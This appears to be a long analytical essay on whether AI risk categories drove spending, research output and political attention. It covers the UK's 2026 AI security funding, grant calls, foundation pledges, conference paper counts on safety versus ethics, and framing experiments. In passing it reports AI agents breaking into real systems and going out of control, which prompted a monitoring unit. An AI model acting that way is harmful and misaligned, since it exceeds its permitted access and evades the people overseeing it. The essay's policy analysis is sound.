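Chatbot dependence harmed people before it became a risk category. OpenAI added its test for dependence six months after the withdrawn update and two months after the Raine lawsuit, so it seems to have been responding to events more than to how the risk was framed. But the events that prompted action had a named victim and a company to sue, as Stone's theory would predict, and the resulting rules cover people who resemble those victims. A gradual loss of power has no such victim. Perhaps no institution is responsible for it yet because the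 evidence is weak, or because every existing category requires an incident. It is difficult to tell which, since no office is collecting the evidence.

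## Whether money followed the categories

In October 2026 the British government announced new money for defences against biological threats, hacking and AI agents that escape control. It named no funding for work on bias or emotional dependence on chatbots. The money seems to have followed the categories, but it may simply reflect how serious each danger is. To find out which, researchers would first have to work out how much went to each danger, and the answer depends a good deal on how they count.

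### How to put a grant under a heading

Open Philanthropy gave $2,869,940 for the first Horizon fellowships and filed the grant under both biosecurity and AI risk, which is a typical problem when counting money by category. If an analyst assigns the grant to whichever purpose seems the main one, the other heading gets nothing. Counting the full sum under both headings is fair to each but counts the same money twice in the combined total. An even split gives each heading about $1.43 million and keeps the total right, although nothing suggests that the fellows divided their time evenly.

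Governments have the same difficulty. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds the AI Security Institute, must assign each budget to a single heading even when the money serves several aims, as DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* explains. In the next year's estimates, DSIT (2026) put AI under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media Sectors", which also covers broadband and the Information Commissioner's Office, which audits recruitment tools for bias. Officials also sort research money into three "buckets", the first two being curiosity-driven research and government priorities, according to a letter to a committee of the UK Parliament. A study of discrimination by hiring software could go into either, and it would not be visible in the totals.

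Some programmes are too broad to classify in advance. The UK government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* covers health service productivity, national security, cyber resilience and computing infrastructure. Anyone who counted it before the government picked the winners would have to guess how much of it was security spending.

Even a perfect classification of spending would not show that a label caused it, because the spending may have come first. Funding announcements are a poor guide to whether spending rose after a label appeared, because they can cover one year or five and can include money officials had already planned to spend.

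### The British package of 24 October 2026

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four items totaling £415 million under the heading "AI Security". EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) calculates a total of £206 million for the other named items.

| Item | £ million | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats (100), and surveillance and medical countermeasures (65) |
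| AI Security Institute | 120 | Tests of AI systems, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI for cyber defence, including a fund for British companies (25) |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investment in British AI companies |
| Research and procurement | 60 | Domestic technology |
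| Local partnerships | 30 | Regional economies |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Economic research, over three years |
| Chip-design academy | 18 | Training |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | Innovation |
| **Total** | **621** | |

Security's share is therefore £415 million of £621 million, or about 67 percent. The government did not publish £621 million as an official total, and other ways of counting give very different shares.

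- Including the help that OpenAI and Anthropic promised the new laboratory, worth up to £200 million, raises the share to about 75 percent.
- Leaving out the countermeasures and the fund for British cyber companies, which are arguably health and industrial policy, lowers it to about 52 percent.
- Counting only the AI Security Institute, whose main job is to study the dangers of AI systems themselves, gives 19 percent.

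The last figure is so low because most of the "AI security" money pays for using AI as a defence. The biosecurity laboratory will look for dangerous pathogens, which would be just as useful in a natural outbreak as in a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot's help. The cyber programmes will use AI to find and fix weaknesses, many of which human hackers could exploit too. This is probably sensible spending, but the £415 million is a poor measure of how much Britain fears AI.

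The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the laboratory as backed by up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that two-thirds of that is credits and access to models rather than cash. A credit probably costs the company less than its stated value, and an unused one costs almost nothing.

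News outlets then applied the security label to the whole package, as in the headlines of Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) and Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m* (2026). About a third of the named money was for other purposes, such as a chip-design academy. A database of AI spending built from headlines would overstate the security total by roughly half.

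HM Treasury also promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. It did not say how many years the £415 million for the four security items would cover, so an exact comparison is impossible. Over four years, that money would come to about £104 million a year, roughly ten times as much as the research on jobs. The gap does not show how much more important ministers thought biological weapons and hacking were than unemployment, because economists mostly need data and salaries, whereas a biology laboratory needs expensive equipment. If AI did put many people out of work, most of the cost would also fall on the welfare and training budgets, which are not labelled as AI spending.

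Four days later the Budget added £24 million for cybersecurity in hospitals, schools and councils, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor AI agents and respond when they go out of control. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the whole package at more than £700 million. The named security items then totalled £479 million, so their share of the package had hardly changed.

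### One institute, two names and a flat budget

The AI Security Institute's budget is a better test than the package, because the institute changed its name in February 2025 and its funding since then is on record. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the financial year and called this "continued investment". The June spending review set aside £240 million for it, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, DSIT (2025) spread that money at £60 million a year until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations".

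The institute's planned budget fell by 9 percent after it adopted the more popular term, and inflation would have reduced its value further. The increase came only in October 2026, when the Treasury promised another £120 million. If that money covers the same four years, it raises the institute's funding by half.

Because of how officials did the bookkeeping, one official table makes it look as if the institute's money arrived when "security" was added to its name. In its estimates for 2025-26, DSIT recorded research spending of £69.0 million on the institute, an increase of "100%" on the year before. The figure for the previous year was zero because officials had treated the institute as established at the start of 2025-26, although it had been testing models since 2023.

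The timing test therefore suggests that the money followed the danger rather than the new name. The money came twenty months after the name changed, and in the last seven of those months Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and AI agents broke into real systems. But the package was also part of the first Budget of a new chancellor, John Healey, a former defence secretary who might have favoured security spending even without those events.

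The American centre has $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That seems no larger than before the centre's two name changes, since Congress had already allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. ABC News seems to have used the British institute's old budget of £60 million. With an extra £30 million a year, the British institute would have about twelve times as much as the American centre.

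Both offices concentrate on biological and chemical weapons and hacking, yet their spending is far apart. This suggests that the choice of categories did not decide how much each government spent, especially since the United States has nearly five times as many people. However, the comparison covers only these two offices. The NSA and the Energy Department also test models, and outsiders cannot break down their budgets. A risk category can have a law, a test and a responsible official before it has a budget, and Trump's June order on hacking gave these agencies new duties without new money.

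### Grant calls and the people who answer them

A risk category attracts researchers most directly through a call for research proposals. The funder names a danger, and applicants must explain how their work relates to it.

Britain's AI institute ran two fairly similar funding calls, one before and one after it was renamed. In October 2024, as the AI Safety Institute, it offered a first round of £4 million for "systemic AI safety", in grants of up to £200,000. Its examples of risks to society included deepfakes and misinformation as well as cyberattacks. On 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the name change, the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund under the AI Security Institute. The fund was for work on security, such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure. The maximum grant was again £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's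 *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so the fund could support at least 25 projects.

The second call offered nearly the same amounts as the first but described the research it would fund differently. A researcher whose work on misinformation fitted easily into the first call would have had to present the subject as a form of misuse in the second. Many could have done that without changing their experiments. "Protecting critical systems from failure" is also broad enough to include much of what people used to call safety. Showing that the new wording changed research would require comparing the winners' work before and after they got the money. The institute had probably also planned the second call before its name changed, since three weeks is very little time to design a grant programme.

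The institute's £15 million alignment fund is clearer evidence that a named category attracts applicants. Hundreds of teams applied, and by February 2026 other contributors, including OpenAI, had helped raise the fund to £27 million. Some applicants already worked on alignment, but the field was too small to account for all of them. The £400,000 Fairness Innovation Challenge had four winners. Bias research had far more established experts than alignment in 2023, so a shortage of potential applicants can't explain why the challenge was so much smaller.

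Ministers can also redirect an existing organisation without a funding call. In July 2025 the technology secretary wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which relies heavily on public money. Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*, confirmed to the House of Lords that the letter had proposed shifting the institute's focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability. A peer had asked how the government would protect funding for AI research outside defence. The worry was reasonable, because an institute with a fixed grant can expand one subject only by shrinking another. The letter is one of the stronger candidates for a case where the framing of AI risk influenced public spending. But European governments were rearming at the time, and a minister who wanted more defence research might have made the same demand of any institute,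 however people described the risks of AI.

### Foundations, companies and their headings

Critics of the catastrophic framing often assume that most private money is behind it. The public pledges are more evenly matched than that.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group | October 2023 | Over $10 million | Tests of frontier models, with later calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents |
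| Ten foundations | November 2023 | An initial $200 million | Democracy and rights, workers, accountability, innovation in the public interest |
| Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving | February 2025 | About $40 million | 21 areas of technical AI safety research |
| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | October 2025 | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |
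| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | $25 billion, with no timetable | Health and curing diseases, and "AI resilience" |

Vice President Harris announced in London that ten foundations had pledged $200 million. Spread over four years, the pledge would have come to about $50 million a year, close to the roughly $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023, according to an estimate Stephen McAleese posted on LessWrong. Present harms were therefore not short of promised money while they were losing priority at Bletchley. The amount of new money was smaller if the pledge included grants the foundations would have made anyway, as joint pledges often do.

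How donors spent their money seems to have mattered more than the amount. Open Philanthropy's grants for RAND and the Horizon fellows were small by the standards of large foundations, but they paid for people who advised officials and legislators. The larger pledges to address present harms covered much more varied work, including community organising, journalism and research on employment. A dollar spent on a congressional fellow is likely to affect a bill more than a dollar spent on a documentary, even if the documentary does more good in other ways.

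Adding up the pledges in the table could count some grants twice, because the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network belonged to both the 2023 group and Humanity AI. The donors also don't divide neatly into two camps, since the Packard Foundation joined both groups and contributed to the AI Safety Fund, whose main sponsors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Among private sources of money, that fund matches the risk categories most closely. Its calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity correspond to dangers its sponsors were already testing for, and a researcher who answered one would produce tests those companies could use. This is a reasonable way to spend a small budget, but it also means the companies' lists of dangers influenced research outside the companies. Still, $10 million is little compared with what they spend on their own safety staff.

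Most foundations' existing priorities probably determined which AI risk categories they funded. Open Philanthropy was making grants on advanced AI years before ChatGPT, and Ford had funded civil rights work for decades before it funded work on algorithms. Each extended its mission to a new technology, much as government agencies did. A new label could have helped by giving several foundations a common purpose, but they seem unlikely to have spent the money on something entirely different without it.

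The OpenAI Foundation could make all the earlier sums look small, since one-fiftieth of its $25 billion would equal Humanity AI's entire five-year budget. It did not say how it would divide the money between curing diseases and AI resilience, and a rapid vaccine programme could reasonably count as either. The term "resilience" draws attention to how well society withstands AI rather than whether companies should build it more slowly. That focus may be more useful for a charity, but it is also convenient for a foundation whose wealth is largely OpenAI shares.

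### Which came first, the heading or the evidence?

The new British unit for rogue agents is the clearest case of funding that followed evidence of a growing danger rather than the naming of a risk category. Loss of control was one of the two main headings at Bletchley in November 2023. For almost three years, the British government paid for research on it, including the alignment fund, but set up no dedicated unit to respond to incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian server in June 2026 and into Hugging Face in July, and the £40 million for the unit followed in October.

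Spending on cyber defence followed a similar course. The three cyber programmes in the October package and the Budget total £154 million, and they came about six months after Mythos showed how quickly a model could find flaws in software. Hacking was an established category long before then, and cyber defence already received public money, so the £154 million adds to a much larger base.

Biology fits this explanation less well. It received the largest single item, £165 million, although nothing in 2026 had changed the evidence about biological misuse as much as Mythos and the break-ins had changed the evidence about hacking. Severity alone may explain the funding, since a pandemic could do far more harm than any cyberattack, and the government would want better surveillance of pathogens even without AI. The category probably helped too. OpenAI and Anthropic both track biological risk in their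 own frameworks, so they had staff who understood the problem and models they could offer on special terms. Ministers could put in £100 million and announce a laboratory worth up to £300 million, whereas nobody had made a comparable offer for a laboratory that studied discrimination.

Persuasion is the reverse case, in which the evidence grew but there was no existing category for it. Britain's institute helped produce the June 2026 study in which AI systems out-persuaded debate champions. Four months later, none of the named items in the package was for protecting people from manipulation. The institute can, and may well, spend some of its extra £120 million on the subject. Ministers could also argue that nobody has yet shown that persuasive models do serious harm, although they did not require such proof for biology.

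## Whether research, media and political attention followed the categories

In 2025, papers on AI safety outnumbered papers on AI ethics at ten leading research conferences, which had not happened in any of the previous five years. Silva and Oduro, who counted the papers, conclude that safety is overshadowing ethics. Their count also shows that ethics research was growing, which makes this conclusion less clear.

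### Ten conferences, six years

Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract. A paper counted as ethics if it mainly concerned harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or privacy loss, and as safety if it concerned aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A second reading removed papers that raised these concerns only in passing.

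| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5 percent) | 1,282 (6.4 percent) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6 percent) | 1,213 (6.0 percent) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2 percent) | 69 (0.3 percent) |

Ethics fell from 90 percent to 49 percent of papers on either ethics or safety, but its share of all accepted papers rose. That second share should have fallen if safety had grown mainly by drawing researchers away from ethics. Ethics might still have grown faster if it had not competed with safety for the same students and reviewers. In 2025, it accounted for only 4.2 percent of papers at the seven general conferences.

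Safety research grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers to 580. This was shortly after the Bletchley summit, Biden's executive order and the release of the first chatbots that researchers everywhere could experiment on. The topics of the papers suggest that the chatbots mattered more than the summit or the order. In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about how models work inside. By 2025, 60 percent were about attacks on models, defences against those attacks and similar controls. Silva and Oduro connect this change with the spread of chat models.

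Conference researchers did not follow the official lists of dangers very closely. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, scheming by AI systems or ways to control those systems. Just one was mainly about biological risk, which was at the top of the companies' list in July 2023. Nearly three-quarters of the papers were about interpretability (the study of how models work inside), red-teaming or alignment training. Some of that work bears on loss of control, and the count leaves out journals, workshops and company reports.

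A likely reason is that some research is much easier to do. About 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, which a student can make with a downloaded model. A trial of whether chatbots help novices in a laboratory needs volunteers, equipment and months of work. Research on people was rare in both fields, at 1 percent of safety papers and 10.5 percent of ethics papers.

### How a definition can produce a gap

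In Silva and Oduro's most striking result, none of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mentioned race at all. This result depends heavily on their definition of safety, which they took from company frameworks. Under their rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. Most papers on racist chatbots would therefore be missing from the safety group, regardless of what safety researchers cared about. Silva and Oduro concede that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction", and offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels.

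How often safety papers mention race depends on which papers count as safety papers. The wording of papers about race is better evidence because it depends less on that classification. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, such as toxicity filters and alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English. These papers could easily have presented that harm as a safety failure.

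The last measure is where the papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 55 percent of the race-focused papers but only 2.5 percent of all papers. This measure depends least on how safety is defined, but some concentration is natural because these conferences exist partly to publish such work.

Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers, but the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people. An abstract that warned only of human extinction would not have counted as mentioning harm to people.

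Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety and got different results. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that the earlier study had classified as safety research, but their own system classified only 27 percent of them that way. It put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two studies classified 81 percent of the ethics papers the same way. Over the whole period, Roytburg and Miller found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many on ethics as on safety. The studies covered somewhat different conferences, but their definitions probably explain much of the difference.

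Silva and Oduro also argue that whether a harm is classed as catastrophe or bias depends on "whose harm is at stake" rather than on its severity. Their counts can't establish this because nobody coded how severe the harms were.

### Two groups of authors

Roytburg and Miller examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They used 216 keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped which researchers had written papers together. About 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

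Specialists usually write with people who share their training, so comparing the result with chance is more useful. Roytburg and Miller made this comparison by shuffling the safety and ethics labels at random among the researchers. In the real network, a chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. With shuffled labels, the figure was 21.5 percent, a real but moderate difference.

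They also warn that the connection between the two fields depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. The subjects also overlap more than the collaborations suggest. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords.

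This divide is older than the categories that governments adopted in 2023, so the categories can't have created it. The divide may instead have influenced the categories. Roytburg and Miller argue that each community gives policymakers an incomplete idea of what it means to align AI, and that policy then reproduces the split. This is plausible, particularly since officials recruited advisers from these communities, but a map of co-authors can't show whether it is right.

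### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025, they classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for areas where AI products could already do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers on generative AI covered any of these areas.

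Strauss and colleagues counted only six company papers and 16 university papers on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion, after dividing the credit for joint papers. None of these dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to the influence of ideas about existential risk. A company that published evidence that its chatbot was addictive could help people sue it. Universities don't sell chatbots, but the gaps in their research were only slightly smaller. This may be partly because they lack access to the companies' records of how people use their products.

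Commercial incentives can also encourage research. Companies have a reason to reduce wrong answers, which annoy paying customers, but less reason to reduce flattery, which often pleases them. The companies published 24 papers on accuracy problems, such as invented facts and coding errors, and the universities published 28. Because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy made up about twice as large a share of the companies' research.

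The search probably missed relevant work. It counted a paper as medical only if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it could miss a study of advice to patients. It also left out system cards, the reports that accompany new models, where companies publish many of their safety tests. Companies also don't publish everything they study. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps because it wanted to keep its findings from competitors.

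OpenAI tracked persuasion as a formal category for the last 15 months of the period, but this does not seem to have led to much published research. In more than five years, the five companies together published only six papers on the whole group of behaviours that includes persuasion.

### Opinion pages and a company's vocabulary

Opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers show little sign that talk of extinction displaced discussion of short-term risks. Of the 74 pieces that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, 31 centred on short-term risks, 11 centred on long-term risks, and 32 made no central argument about risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on long-term risks, and politicians wrote none.

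The sample is small. The three coders divided the texts among themselves, so another reader might have classified some differently. The sample also ends on 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed his order and before most of the official categories existed, so the study can't show whether newspapers followed them.

The balance may also depend on the outlet. In the Lex Fridman podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. A host interested in superintelligence is likely to invite people who want to discuss it.

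OpenAI's writing changed with its audience. Wilfley and colleagues found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website, but in 31 of its 180 research publications, where academic readers expect some discussion of ethics. The website article that used such words most often announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included "ethics". Because OpenAI used these words at different rates for different audiences, its vocabulary can't be a simple measure of its priorities.

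Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, more than in any later year, though OpenAI was not especially interested in government that year. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its actions.

Wilfley and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI relabelled old articles. For example, it moved its 2023 essay on planning for artificial general intelligence from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". The text apparently stayed the same, and nothing suggests that the relabelling changed the company's work.

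### Headlines about extinction

Counts can show what people wrote about, but not why. Experiments are better at establishing causes because the researcher decides who sees which message.

In 2023, critics of the Bletchley agenda argued that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, using hypotheses written down in advance. Two experiments took place in the United States and one was split between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, which presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, as a source of immediate harms or as beneficial. A control group saw no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes.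 In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they answered all three questions.

As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points.

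One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 participants, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. It is therefore reasonable to treat the earlier result as a fluke.

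Some commentators have drawn too much from these experiments. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more carefully counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

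The review's caution is justified because the reported results are all ratings. A person can rate every danger as serious, but a minister with money for one new team has to choose among them. The participants also read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas an official may hear about the same danger from the same advisers for years.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Another experiment involved politicians, who did not have to choose between dangers either. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, 2023). The Living Library carried an account of the experiment.

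Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) gives as examples a story about growing competition between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link to learn more, or registered for or attended a webinar.

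Stories raised engagement by 34 percent compared with the control group, and expert information raised it by 28 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 out of 1,000 offices would have responded anyway, a story would bring the number to 134. The ethical and competitive versions did equally well.

This counts against a strong effect of framing, at least on whether a legislator's office takes a first look. It is better evidence about politics than a survey of the public, because real offices chose whether to spend a little time on real emails. But a click is a very small commitment, and an assistant may have made it. The experiment also included no message about biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. The emails about competition with China came closest to the security framing that later became important in Washington.

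A repeat of the experiment today might produce different results. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states with less experience with AI policy, and most states have gained experience since. If the partisan divisions that Jacobson and colleagues described have hardened, "ethics" and "competition" may also attract different legislators now.

### From attention to money

Framing that affects opinions or clicks may not affect a budget. A legislator who opens a story about a wrongful arrest might hold a hearing on facial recognition, but would then have to write a bill, find a majority and persuade colleagues to fund it. Lobbyists and existing agencies can intervene at each step. Framing could have a large effect on the first click and little on the final vote, or the reverse if, for instance, "national security" brings in allies whom "ethics" does not.

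The public's ability to worry about two things at once does not show that officials or researchers can work on both. The conference papers provide some direct evidence about researchers, since ethics at least kept its share of them. Officials have not had a comparable test. An experimenter could give them identical evidence about several AI dangers under different headings and ask them to divide a fixed sum among the dangers, as Xing and colleagues did with financial aid. Even if the money were imaginary, the officials would have to choose, which neither headlines nor emails required.

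The timing of the research boom also reveals little about whether the categories caused it, because the new categories and the new chatbots arrived together. OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework offers a better test. Strauss and colleagues' count ends in March 2025, one month before that decision and six months before Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Extending the count to the end of 2026 and including system cards would show whether the two companies' research on persuasion moved in opposite directions. AI's growing ability to persuade would have given both companies a reason to do more of this research, so a fall at OpenAI alongside a rise at Google DeepMind would be fairly strong evidence that the categories influenced it.
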